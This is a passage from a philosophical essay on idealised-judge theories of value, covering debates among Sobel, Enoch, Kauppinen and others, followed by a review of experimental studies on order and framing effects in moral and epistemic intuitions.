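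These precautions make sense even if there is no independent fact about which flavour the taster should prefer, because they give the taster an accurate impression of what each flavour is like. Sobel says that idealising desires likewise tracks existing facts about what an option would be like, which are not facts about value. He borrows a phrase from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of a person with a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting something would involve.

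Sobel argues that without an accurate forecast of what an option would be like, we want it as we falsely imagine it. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart imagines a happy marriage, but she would not get one. If getting what we want is what benefits us, it matters whether we really want what we would get. Subjectivists therefore have a reason to idealise that comes from their own theory.

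Sobel also disputes Enoch's assumption that subjectivists should favour actual desires unless they have a special reason not to. Enoch argues that these theories are attractive because they connect a person's good to the person as they actually are. Railton, for example, wanted an account on which nobody's good could be intolerably alien to them. Sobel replies that we seldom feel alienated from what we would want if we knew more. Visitors ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be odd for them to refuse to ask because the answer might give them a new desire. Enoch's version would count every actual desire, even those a person would rather not have. This matters because Enoch allows that if subjectivists had no initial reason to prefer actual desires, the better answers they get by idealising would be reason enough to do it.

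Enoch rejected Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and they still disagreed in 2018, when Enoch reviewed Sobel's book defending subjectivism. A critic can ask whether a vivid forecast always improves a desire. A patient who imagines every cut of the scalpel may stop wanting an operation that would save their sight. Sobel can answer that a perfect forecast would include the years of sight just as vividly. This answer seems right to me for the patient, whose own life contains both the operation and the years that follow, but moral questions usually involve several lives.

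### From a person's good to right and wrong

Kauppinen sees no prospect of extending Sobel's reply to moral value. With a perfect forecast, the parents choosing between two schools would know what their child's days would be like at each, and what would happen to the children at the local school if families like theirs left. But a selfish parent could grasp all of this and still want the private school as it really is. Sobel's rationale supports full information and vivid imagination, but it gives the parents no reason to be impartial, and impartiality is central to Firth's observer. Sobel confines his argument to well-being, although he thinks it extends to reasons for action.

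Sobel mentions another rationale that might apply more broadly. If reason's job is to discover what is true, then desires formed with complete and accurate information are as rational as desires can be. But he doubts that subjectivists had this in mind, since Williams asked only that people have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that they imagine accurately. The rationale also supports impartiality only if partial people are irrational, which a well-informed egoist would deny.

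Kauppinen's own reason for idealising, which he takes from David Hume and Adam Smith, is practical: our uncorrected attitudes cause problems by our own standards. Hume noticed that if we judge everything by self-love and by sympathy for those close to us, we run into "perpetual contradictions" with people whose position differs from ours. Kauppinen therefore proposes that moral evaluation serves to reliably prevent conflict between people with competing goals, so that more of them get what they want. He tentatively suggests that the best point of view for this is that of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator with otherwise normal emotions. Other problems call for other ideal judges. We should defer to experienced and unprejudiced critics to avoid boredom, and we need a well-informed adviser to avoid harming our own interests.

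On this account, idealising solves a problem we have, whether or not there is an independent truth to find, just as changing the battery ends the endless afternoon. The account also explains why the moral judge should be impartial, which Sobel's rationale cannot. However, it makes the judge's authority depend on the problem we want solved. One might object that people who campaigned against slavery caused conflict. Kauppinen could answer that slaveholders and the people they enslaved were in conflict all along, and that force only hid it. He can't give that answer about the lamb, which has no part in human quarrels. His spectator might sympathise with it, but the aim of helping people get along doesn't explain why the spectator should.

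Dale Dorsey, who also writes about a person's own good, argues that both sides have overlooked the different roles idealisation can play. On his view, it helps to identify what someone really values. Suppose a man says that he values solitude, but careful reflection reveals that he only wants colleagues to stop interrupting him. Even before he reflected, he valued being left to work, and he could have been wrong about that. The natural rationale then applies again, even though his good still depends on what he values. This neatly avoids Enoch's problem for well-being, but it doesn't extend easily to right and wrong, because two parents who discover what they really value may find that they value different things.

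### Colours in normal light

In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) defends idealisation in a theory of reasons for action. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if they would be disposed to do it on the basis of that fact when rational. He compares reasons with colours. Some philosophers argue from the science of vision that things have colours only in relation to creatures with colour vision, even though grass seems to be green whether or not anyone can see it. They might say that something is green if an ordinary perceiver would judge it green in normal light. This standard specifies conditions for judging colour, although on their view there is no perceiver-independent colour for those conditions to reveal.

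Jurjako takes the comparison to show that we can revise our view of reasons as we might revise our view of colours. He thinks the main purpose of idealisation is to separate appearance from reality, so that people can be wrong about their reasons. He also offers a defence that requires no revision, citing surveys which suggest that, contrary to Enoch's assumption, ordinary people do not clearly regard moral and other normative truths as independent of us.

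Jurjako's critics question both defences. Attila Tanyi objects that such surveys conflict and collect unconsidered answers. Jurjako replies that newer studies encourage participants to reflect. Yifan Sun thinks the surveys are neutral about whether people are objectivists. Jurjako accepts this, because Enoch's argument works only if people are committed to independent values, so neutrality is enough to block it.

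Tanyi also points out that little changes if we revise our theory of colour, whereas reasons might lose their authority altogether if they depended on us. Jurjako answers that he explains reasons in terms of rationality and does not try to reduce rationality to anything non-normative, so some authority remains. Sun raises the worry about morality in particular: we normally think that moral reasons apply to people whatever they want, and a revision that gave this up might leave the idea of a moral reason with no purpose. Jurjako says that moral reasons are not his main concern, but he suspects that moral practice would survive, because rules for living together are useful and most people will usually find it reasonable to follow widely shared norms. He may well be right, but hard cases are often those in which shared norms conflict or give no clear answer, so their general usefulness doesn't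 tell us what to do.

Voin Milevski worries about circularity. If correct judgements are simply those a rational person would endorse, there may be no independent way to tell correct judgements from incorrect ones. Jurjako replies that his theory is about what reasons are, and that how we discover them is a separate question. Similarly, we can say what it is for grass to be green before deciding how to check someone's report that it is green.

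A more serious weakness of the comparison with colour is that people roughly agree about what counts as normal light, but nobody has identified a moral equivalent. Allowing for error is not enough to justify idealisation, because almost any standard allows for it. Even if the truth were whatever I thought on Tuesdays, I could be wrong on other days. Jurjako does have a reason to choose rationality as the standard, since we already expect reasons to guide rational people. But his notion of rationality is deliberately thin. In its most basic form it is close to taking effective means to one's ends, and he does not assume that it would lead everyone to the same judgements.

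### When the ideal self is in a different position

Even with a good reason to idealise, we can go wrong by changing the facts we wanted the ideal person to judge. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Consider a shopper who doesn't know how a farm treats its chickens and wonders whether to ask. The shopper's fully informed self already knows and would have no reason to ask. If the shopper should do whatever that self would do, we get the absurd result that the shopper shouldn't bother to find out.

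In Michael Smith's example, which Jurjako retells, a squash player lacks calm rather than information. He loses so badly that he feels humiliated and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But if he walks over while enraged, he may hit his opponent, so it would be better for him to leave the court politely.

Smith avoids both mistakes with what he calls the advice model, which treats the ideal self as an adviser rather than an example to copy. An ideal adviser would tell the shopper to ask about the chickens and the player to leave the court. Both answers are right because the adviser's knowledge and calm aren't treated as part of the shopper's or the player's situation.

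Idealising can still cause trouble by changing the adviser. Sobel once argued that it is hard to see how anyone could have a perfect forecast of all their possible first kisses. After experiencing one, an adviser might remember what it was like, but could no longer experience the others as someone who has never kissed anyone would. This matters to Sobel's reply to Enoch, because Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses its rationale to the extent that it cannot guarantee a perfect forecast.

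The advice model also does not specify what the adviser cares about. The squash player's adviser might want him to leave only because an assault charge would ruin his career. That reason would be enough for advice about the player's own good, but a moral adviser should also care what happens to the opponent. If we add concern for other people to the adviser's description, we need a reason, which raises Enoch's question again.

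### Hard cases on the two views

Enoch's argument doesn't count against the tracking view, because on that view we improve the judge for the same reason we improve a watch, which is to make it more accurate. We can check a watch against other clocks, but we can check a verdict about the lamb only by asking whether people with the judge's traits do well in cases where we are already confident of the answer. If they do, the ideal judge has the authority of a good expert, whose opinion should usually count for more than ours.

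Someone who holds the constituting view has to justify each of the judge's traits without assuming the answer to the case. For the school question, the available rationales together provide much of that justification. Sobel's rationale supports requiring the judge to grasp fully and vividly what each choice would be like for the parents' child. Kauppinen's supports requiring the judge to give a fair hearing to other families, whom the parents have to live with. The weight each consideration should get would then depend on how a judge with these traits responds.

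The case of the lamb is harder because none of these rationales settles whether impartial concern should extend to animals. Suppose one theorist includes concern for animals in the description of the ideal judge, as Campbell does, and another leaves it out. On the tracking view, one of them may have described a worse judge, and we might learn which through further argument. On the constituting view, the two descriptions would make different moral claims true, so we could not choose between them by asking which judge is more accurate.

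## Whether ideal conditions would give one answer that we could know

If different ideal judges would make different moral claims true, anyone who holds the constituting view has to specify which judge they mean. Asking for a judge who knows more but keeps the same values doesn't help. That would work for a machine programmed with a single goal, because we could leave the goal alone and improve everything else. But most people's values are a mix of principles, loyalties, habits and feelings that often conflict, and the purpose of idealising is to get a coherent view out of them.

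A theorist could specify the ideal conditions without reference to the person, let the person's actual attitudes determine them, or appeal to the attitudes the person would have once idealised.

### Full information and galaxy Joe

Full information is the best candidate for a condition that applies to everyone, because no later discovery can show that someone who knows all the facts decided too soon. But parents who know everything about two schools can still be torn between their own child and other people's, so the theorist has to add a condition that resolves such conflicts. Philosophers often add calm, although anger sometimes makes an injustice more vivid. On the tracking view, we could test this choice by comparing calm judges with angry ones in cases where we are sure of the answer. On the constituting view, there is no independent answer to compare them with, so a preference for calm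 looks like one of the theorist's own values.

Reflective equilibrium raises the same problem, because someone has to decide how much a principle's simplicity counts against an intuition that conflicts with it. Simple theories have often turned out to be true in physics, but this is a reason to borrow its standards for ethics only if ethics also has an independent truth that simple theories tend to capture. On the constituting view, ethics has no such truth.

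Full information would also transform whoever had it. Imagine a man called Joe acquires it, along with a brain the size of a galaxy to hold it. This "galaxy Joe" shows the original Joe his ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors. He can't explain its appeal in terms Joe would understand, but he says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. The patterns aren't conscious, as far as he can explain it simply. Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him this would be a terrible mistake.

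Joe has to decide whether galaxy Joe has discovered something valuable or has only come to hold values that are alien to him. Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but this doesn't settle the question, because he would also agree with any values a brain surgeon gave him. On the tracking view, there is a fact about whether galaxy Joe is right, but Joe may have no way to find it out. On the constituting view, galaxy Joe is right if the process that produced him was ideal, and whether it was ideal is what Joe wants to know. Nobody would decide whether to put down a sick dog by asking what it would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy. A theorist who thinks the answer to this kind of question has authority for people needs to explain why people differ from dogs in this respect.

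### Persuasion and brainwashing

Much smaller changes are also hard to assess. Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, who care only about themselves. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, and a judge with full information would presumably have read it. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Now she would call this brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would say that it had opened her eyes.

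We might call an influence brainwashing if it could have convinced the person of anything, as a powerful hypnotist could. But people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and we don't usually think they have been brainwashed. The novel, meanwhile, works because of its content, and nobody could use it to promote altruism. Similarly, users of a machine that produces intense bliss come to think that this bliss is the highest good, and they may have either learned something about pleasure or become addicts.

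Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a fully informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. The convert wants his actual self to follow him, but Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable to do so merely because the convert wants it. He proposes that an ideal adviser should give only advice that the person could in principle reasonably accept, meaning that someone the person has good reason to trust could see its justification. This test excludes the convert's advice and perhaps the egoist's. However, it relies on a prior idea of what is reasonable, so a theorist who uses it cannot then define what is reasonable by what the adviser wants.

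Defenders of the tracking view can say that persuasion responds to signs of the truth, whereas brainwashing would have worked whatever the truth was. But they may still be unable to classify the novel without first deciding whether egoism is true. Defenders of the constituting view can't draw the line this way, because on their view there is no independent truth to appeal to. They can still rule out a good deal without a complete account of brainwashing, since any sensible description of ideal conditions would exclude lies, threats and mind-altering drugs.

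### Letting people choose their own ideal

The theorist might let each person's actual attitudes determine which changes count as improvements. The altruist could then refuse to read the novel. But people can be as undecided about how to reflect as they are about what is right. Telling them to choose a method of reflection by using the best one doesn't help, because they haven't decided which one is best.

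It is also unclear why attitudes to reflection should overrule other attitudes. Suppose Harriet wants a colleague to fail but wishes she did not want this. Her wish is itself one of her desires, so a theorist who makes the natural assumption that her ideal self would lack this spite has to explain why the wish should take priority merely because it is about another desire. Worse, this option means that people cannot be wrong about the procedure. If someone wants to fix all their beliefs at the age of twenty and never hear another argument, their ideal judge will remain ignorant for ever, and nobody can correctly tell them that they chose badly.

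The obvious reply is that they would choose differently if they were better informed. This appeals to their idealised attitudes, which is circular until we specify the idealisation. Requiring that the resulting person approve of the procedure isn't enough, because a successfully brainwashed person would approve of the brainwashing. Any limit on how far to improve the judge also seems arbitrary, unless more thought eventually stops changing the answer. If the right answer is whatever ten copies of you would agree on after a thousand years of thought, a hundred copies with a million years might correct something the ten had missed.

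Some people accept that at some point we simply have to choose which of our possible selves to listen to. That can be a reasonable attitude to one's own life, but it is much less satisfactory for questions of right and wrong. If Harriet chooses to listen to a spiteful version of herself, her choice does not settle how she may treat her colleague.

### Three claims and three conclusions

Even if everyone uses the same procedure, they can end up in different places by considering things in a different order. Singer's pond suggests three claims that many people find plausible:

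- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy an expensive suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of these claims are consistent, but the three cannot all be true. Suppose a reasoner considers them one at a time and rejects any claim that conflicts with those already accepted. They will accept the first two and reject the last. If the claim that there is no difference comes last, they will conclude that the cases differ. If the claim about buying a suit comes last, they will conclude that they must donate the money. If the claim about the drowning child comes last, they will conclude that they may let the child drown. Two of the six possible orders lead to each conclusion.

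This reasoner is too rigid to be ideal. A better one would consider the three claims together and give up the one they were least sure of. Hardly anyone would give up the claim about the drowning child, so the most disturbing conclusion would be ruled out. But how sure people are of a claim can depend on the order in which they encounter cases and arguments. Someone who has donated for years before hearing an argument that distance matters may find it weaker than someone who heard it before donating. Going over everything again will help only if the reasoner's earlier conclusions don't influence the second attempt.

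On the tracking view, at most one of the three conclusions is correct, so this kind of path dependence shows that the procedure is unreliable. On the constituting view, if all three reasoners met the ideal conditions, none of them is mistaken. The theorist must then add another condition or accept that the question has no single answer. Voting on each claim separately would not help, because two of the three reasoners accept each claim, so they would adopt all three and return to the original contradiction.

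### One person with many ideal selves

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that even a single person will usually have many ideal selves who disagree. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, good relationships and interesting work, and cares intensely about the environment. If she were fully informed and coherent, she might become a marine biologist, a climate scientist, an investor in green technology or a terrorist who blows up coal-fired power stations. On the theories Horne is discussing, a person's desires determine their reasons and their good, so no independent moral rule excludes the terrorist.

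We could give priority to the ideal self that preserves most of Greenie's present values. Horne replies that there is no clear way to count values, and that we idealise because present values may depend on ignorance and mistakes. Her ideal selves could instead vote, perhaps by ranking the options and awarding points for each position. Horne is fairly confident that some voting method would produce a winner, and thinks extreme options might tend to lose. But Greenie might see little reason to follow the result, since the selves who supported the winning option could have done so for incompatible reasons.

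Horne's solution is to ask which ideal self Greenie would choose if she knew about all of them. She should then do what that self would want her to do. Every candidate is already informed and coherent, so her choice doesn't bring back the errors that idealisation removed. This is an attractive way to decide between marine biology and climate science. But Horne allows that Greenie might look at the terrorist and feel that this is what she has been looking for all along. The people who work at the power station would have no say in that choice, so the proposal fails as an account of right and wrong.

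### Knowing incompatible lives from the inside

Perhaps no single judge could fully understand all the options. In papers from 1994 and 1995, Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati argued that one person cannot be fully acquainted with lives that require very different personalities. They were discussing what is good for a person, but the objection also applies to Firth's observer, who has to imagine vividly how an act would affect everyone involved.

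Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains the objection by contrasting the choice between such lives with the choice between ice cream flavours. You can try liquorice and then peach without becoming a different person. Someone choosing between a life of caring closely about other people and one of stubborn insensitivity is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

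A blog post co-written by crazy88 describes a way round this problem that Sobel considered. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Forgetting stops one life from affecting how the adviser experiences another, but the adviser still has to compare them from a single point of view. Someone who remembers being both a monk and a gambler may no longer be able to grasp what gambling was like for someone who had never been a monk. Sobel also suggested that the process might drive the adviser mad. Even a sane adviser, having lived far better lives, might conclude that their ordinary self would be better off dead.

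The best replies require less of the ideal adviser. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, and that her argument is about *full* information. It might not apply to a theory that requires only what the person is capable of knowing. The writer Gwern surveys several other replies in *Against utilitarianism*. Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Michael Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Gwern adds that Sobel assumes the judge must never err, a standard that a judge using almost any moral theory would fail.

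The post co-written by crazy88 proposes a parliament in which versions of a person who have lived different lives vote and bargain. No member has to understand every life, but then no member can compare them all. The post recommends the parliament as a way of finding out what someone values, and accepts that it may fail as a definition of value. The tracking and constituting views differ in the same way. A judge who understands each life fairly well can still provide good evidence of an independent truth, but a theory that defines rightness by the verdict of a being that could not exist needs a different definition. Requiring the judge to have less information would help, but the theorist would have to decide how much less, and that choice might affect the verdict.

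Rosati also doubts that people must care what their ideal selves want for them. Someone without empathy may be unmoved by what an empathetic ideal self wants. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers part of her argument by counting people's ideals about who to be among their motivations. A person who lacks empathy but wants to have it may then care what the ideal self wants. This problem is less serious for morality than for a person's own good, since few people think that cruelty becomes permissible when the cruel person doesn't care.

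### Predicting the verdict

Even if a single ideal judge would give a definite verdict, we may be unable to find out what it is. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, uses this doubt to explain why Hume, as he reads him, did not make an ideal observer the standard for judging character. A person's character has subtle and distant effects that nobody can trace. People who disagree about those effects will also disagree about how an all-knowing observer would react to them, so appealing to the observer gives them no common standard. Hume instead asked people to consider how such a character tends to affect those around the person who has it, which almost everyone can do.

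Kawall answers that we can predict reactions we could never share. We can work out how a bat will behave without having echolocation ourselves. An ideal observer theory is an account of what makes acts right, and we can use any effective method to find out which acts are right. For example, we can talk to others, who may notice prejudices we have missed in ourselves. These methods don't make anyone certain, but few philosophers now think that knowledge requires certainty.

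Kawall also does not expect the observer's extra knowledge to have bizarre effects. An observer's opinion of a white lie could in principle depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, but we have no reason to believe that it does. Kawall's evidence comes from people of exceptional character, such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and in 1933 opened a house in New York for people struggling through the Depression. Day knew a great deal about poverty, and there is no sign that irrelevant facts, such as the movements of comets, influenced her judgements.

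Some consequences are impossible to foresee, so careful people will sometimes do what the observer considers wrong. Kawall argues that their acts can still be morally justified, and that they don't deserve blame. He also doubts that Hume's standard is easier to apply, because people hide their motives and it is often unclear who counts as affected. A politician's circle, for example, may include a whole country.

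Kawall's replies work well for easy cases. We can be confident that an ideal observer would condemn torture, because it is hard to see what further knowledge would make someone approve of it. In hard cases, we do not know whether further knowledge or a better character would change our minds, and admirable people disagree. Day remained a pacifist throughout the Second World War, while the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer joined the conspiracy against Hitler. Kawall suggests making the observer virtuous as well as omniscient, which would make people like Day better evidence of its views. But he acknowledges that this requires an independent account of the virtues, and that account may be as controversial as the hard case itself.

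If we cannot predict the ideal judge's verdict, then on the tracking view it gives us no evidence about the moral truth, although we may have other evidence. On the constituting view, we also don't know what is right or wrong. That doesn't refute the constituting view, since some moral truths may be unknowable, but it means the view can't help someone decide whether to eat the lamb.

### Questions that may have no single answer

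Ideal judges might also fail to give one answer because the question doesn't have one. If rescuing the drowning child would cost you $5, you must do it. If it would cost everything you own and leave your own children destitute, perhaps you need not. Suppose the cost rises from $5 one dollar at a time. It is hard to believe that one more dollar could end the duty, yet the duty may be gone by the time the cost reaches everything you own.

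This kind of vagueness has three main explanations. There may be an exact limit that we cannot discover, our moral words may be too imprecise to pick one out, or the moral facts themselves may be unsettled in the middle of the series. Miriam Schoenfield argues that if a robust form of moral realism is true, the facts must be unsettled, because the other explanations don't work for moral vagueness. In that case, a judge who tracked the truth would decline to say yes or no at some prices.

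Tom Dougherty suggests that when morality leaves a question open, people can sometimes settle it by making promises, giving consent or adopting conventions. For example, neighbours who live beside a dangerous pond could agree how much each will spend on rescues, and they would then have an obligation they did not clearly have before.

The choice between two schools may be open for a different reason. Suppose that neither school seems better overall. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one of them, such as better lunches, should make it the better choice. But better lunches may not settle the matter for the parents. The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes from examples like this that two options can be "on a par", meaning that we can compare them even though neither is better and they are not equal. A critic can reply that one school may in fact be better, and that the parents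 are too unsure which one it is for a small improvement to remove their doubt.

If it is vague which school is better, the question has no settled answer, but if the schools are on a par, the answer is that neither is better. An ideal judge could be completely confident of this, and the parents would do nothing wrong whichever school they chose. Chang does not think that people should pick at random in such cases. Horne quotes her remark that a life made up of arbitrary choices "makes a travesty of the human condition". Chang thinks that when our existing reasons don't settle a choice, we can create new ones by committing ourselves to an option. By committing themselves to the local school, the parents could gain a new reason to choose it.

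The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to treating "there is no right answer" as the default when we cannot find one. Being unable to decide shows only that we are uncertain. The claim that neither choice is better is itself a moral judgement and needs as much support as the claim that one of them is. Dworkin is right about this, but the examples of the rescue that requires a growing sacrifice and of the better lunches are meant to provide that support. They make it plausible that some moral questions have no single answer, but they do not show that whether to eat the lamb is one of them.

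On the tracking view, Dworkin's warning also applies to disagreement between ideal judges, because one of them may have missed the truth. Someone who holds the constituting view cannot say this about judges who meet every condition.

### What partial agreement would settle

A good theory can leave some questions open. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* points out that a good definition of baldness should not draw a sharp line between two heads with almost the same amount of hair. Similarly, an account of well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of possible lives. So the value of partial agreement depends on which questions it covers and how specific it is.

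Sobel calls agreement thicker when its object is more specific. Two people who want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud agree more thickly than two people who want to hear some music. If ideal judges agreed only that animals deserve appropriate consideration, this would not help anyone decide what to eat. Agreement that it is wrong to keep chickens in constant pain to make eggs slightly cheaper would settle an important practical question, even if the judges remained divided about the lamb.

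A theorist who holds the constituting view could say that a moral claim is true if every acceptable ideal judge would accept it, false if every one would reject it, and otherwise unsettled. The theorist would then not have to choose a single description of the ideal. But the egoist who has read the novel would reject many claims that the other judges accept, so counting him as an acceptable judge would leave very little settled. The theorist still needs a reason to exclude him that doesn't assume egoism is false.

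On the tracking view, agreement among judges is evidence, and it is strongest when they began with different moral views and met the arguments in different orders. Judges who disagree may still have narrowed the question. If they differ only about how much the lamb's lost years count, for example, they have all rejected the view that the loss doesn't matter.

The three claims about the suit also allow partial agreement. Two of the three possible conclusions keep the belief that it is wrong to let the child drown. If we have good grounds for excluding the reasoner who gives up that belief, the others agree about the pond and disagree only about whether the distant child's case is different.

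## Experiments on how stable moral intuitions are

The three claims about the suit showed how a reasoner's conclusion might depend on the order in which they considered things. Experimenters can test whether this happens to real people by presenting the same case after different cases, or in different words.

### When the previous case matters

An experiment about knowledge, not morality, made many philosophers worry about how stable intuitions are. *The instability of philosophical intuitions* (Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, 2008) used a story called Truetemp, which comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. In the paper's version, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature around him, but he has no idea that this has happened. One day he comes to believe that it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. Lehrer thought that such a person doesn't *know*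 the temperature, even though his belief is true and comes from a reliable process.

About 220 students rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that Charles knows. Students who read about Charles first gave an average rating of 2.8. The average was 2.4 among those who had just read a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemistry professor learns from a leading journal that mixing two floor cleaners produces a poisonous gas. It was 3.2 among those who had just read about Dave, who gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and happens to be right. Students apparently judged Charles by contrast with the case they had just read. Swain and colleagues concluded that philosophers who rely on intuitions could no longer "rest comfortably in their armchairs".

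When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,626 people, they found hardly any difference between the averages, which were 3.47 after the professor, 3.61 with no earlier case and 3.53 after Dave.

Order effects in moral cases are easier to reproduce. The best-known example uses two trolley cases, diverting the trolley (Switch) and pushing the man (Footbridge). In one experiment, 94% of people who saw Switch first found it acceptable to turn the trolley, but only 78% of those who had just considered Footbridge did. By contrast, about as many people accepted pushing the man when they saw Footbridge second (46%) as when they saw it first (48%). With only 31 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on Footbridge, but other experiments have also found that order barely changes verdicts on it.

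*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online survey of this research, describes the pattern as a ratchet, in which an earlier case can make people stricter about a later one but not more lenient. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) extends the finding to law. Participants decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases, each made up of one case that people generally view favourably when they see it alone and one that they view unfavourably. Again, the order of the cases affected the verdict on only one of them.

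### Wright on confidence and clear cases

A defender of intuitions could accept some instability if people could tell which of their intuitions were unstable. Two studies in Wright's *On intuitional stability* (2010) suggest that they often can.

All four cases in the first study were about knowledge. Students read about the professor, Dave, Charles and Suzy, who correctly believes that she is looking at a barn but doesn't realise that the area is full of fake barn fronts. They answered yes or no to whether each person knew, then rated their confidence. The professor was meant to be a clear case of knowledge and Dave a clear case of its absence. Charles was not meant to be a clear case, and answers about him varied considerably with the order of the cases. The share of students who said he knew the temperature was 55% after Dave, 40% after the professor and 26% after Suzy.

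In the second study, students read nine cases in three sets of three, and Wright varied both the order of the sets and the order within them. Some of the cases were again about knowledge. One set contained the Dave case, a case in which a woman sees an apple on her kitchen counter in good light, and a version of Truetemp close to Lehrer's original, in which a surgeon implants a thermometer in Charles's head. This time 84% said Charles knew the temperature after reading about Dave, compared with 57% after reading about the apple. Other cases were moral, and students judged whether an act was right or wrong. The comparison of orders for these cases was small, with about 30 students in each group.

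Wright found that verdicts on many of the cases were stable, and that people were more confident about these than about the cases on which answers shifted. This is encouraging for someone who trusts easy cases, because low confidence can warn people that their verdict may be unstable. Someone who hesitates over Charles, for example, has more reason to discount their verdict than someone who feels no hesitation about the professor.

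The later replications only partly reproduced the Truetemp results. With 740 participants and the wording from Wright's first study, agreement was again lower after the professor (41%) than after Dave (57%), but reading about Suzy raised agreement to 52%, whereas Wright had found that it lowered agreement. With Lehrer's version and 555 participants, agreement was 65% after the apple and 68% after Dave, too close to count as an effect. Participants weren't asked how confident they were, so these replications didn't test Wright's main finding.

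According to a model developed by the psychologist Asher Koriat, the more confident someone feels about an intuition, the more likely other people are to share it. People could therefore be confident in a popular intuition that is mistaken. Wright's evidence supports using confidence to predict whether an answer will stay the same, but it would take a further argument to show that confidence also predicts whether the answer is correct.

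### How large the effects are

Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that moral intuitions need independent confirmation, cites framing effects as evidence that they are unreliable. These are cases where a person's verdict depends on the wording or order in which they meet the case. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that showing such effects exist is not enough, because reliability depends on how likely framing is to change a person's verdict. If it changed only one verdict in a thousand, it would not be a cause for concern.

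Demaree-Cotton estimates this likelihood by comparing the percentages that experimenters report for each frame. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in a car he sells her. Participants rated his behaviour in versions where Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger version came first, 88% rated the lie as worse if he told it to a friend, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. From this 22-point difference, she infers a 22% chance that a participant's answer depended on the order and a 78% chance that it did not.

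She repeats the calculation for every suitable study she could find. Among the results that showed a significant effect, the estimated chance that an answer would have stayed the same ranges from 60% to 96% and averages 80%. The average would have been higher if she had included the many comparisons that showed no effect. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45% probability of error. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is probably enough for a belief to be justified, though later evidence could defeat that justification.

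She also expects framing to affect everyday verdicts less than this. Many of the experiments use strange dilemmas in which it is hard to see what is right, and research outside ethics suggests that framing matters less when people hold strong views. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child. His claim is plausible but, as Demaree-Cotton says, it needs testing, and experimenters have had little reason to run studies in which they expect everyone to give the same answer. Most of what they know about framing therefore comes from harder cases than Singer's pond.

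Demaree-Cotton's estimate may understate the problem if several frames act on us at once. If four independent influences each had a 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that none did would be only about 41%. She replies that nobody has investigated how such influences combine. The estimate is also ambiguous, since 20% could mean that everyone is vulnerable some of the time or that a fifth of people are vulnerable all of the time. She suspects that the truth lies between the two, but the experiments she surveys do not settle the question.

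The largest synthesis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), is less reassuring. It combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared a description in terms of gains, such as lives saved, with an equivalent one in terms of losses. The model for this research is the disease problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless we act. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the options were described this way, 72% of participants preferred the certain one. When they were described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the certain option, only 22% preferred it.

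The effect averaged 0.50 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) across the experiments that gave each frame to a different group. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person under one frame would score higher than about 69% of people under the other, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

But journals are more likely to publish striking results, and McDonald and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak effects were missing. To correct for this, they added 93 imaginary results of that kind, which reduced the estimate to 0.22. The average person under one frame would then score higher than about 59% of people under the other. This effect is small but still clearly distinguishable from zero.

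McDonald and colleagues think their results lend support to doubts about the reliability of moral judgement. In one of their comparisons, 207 of the 243 measured effects came from the disease problem or a variation on it. Demaree-Cotton had left that problem out because it asks people which programme they favour, not what is morally right, whereas McDonald and colleagues count decisions made on behalf of others as moral judgements. Either way, choosing between saving 200 people for certain and gambling on saving 600 is a hard case, so wavering over it is poor evidence that people would waver over an easy one, such as whether to rescue a child from a pond.

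### What a gap between two groups proves

A framing effect guarantees an amount of error that can be calculated exactly. Suppose 60% of one group call an act permissible under one wording, and 75% of a similar group call it permissible under another. Suppose also that the wording makes no moral difference, so the right answer is the same for both groups.

We can work out a minimum error rate without a moral theory, because the two groups' error rates differ by 15 percentage points whichever answer is right. Neither rate can be below zero, so the higher one is at least 15% and the average of the two is at least 7.5%.

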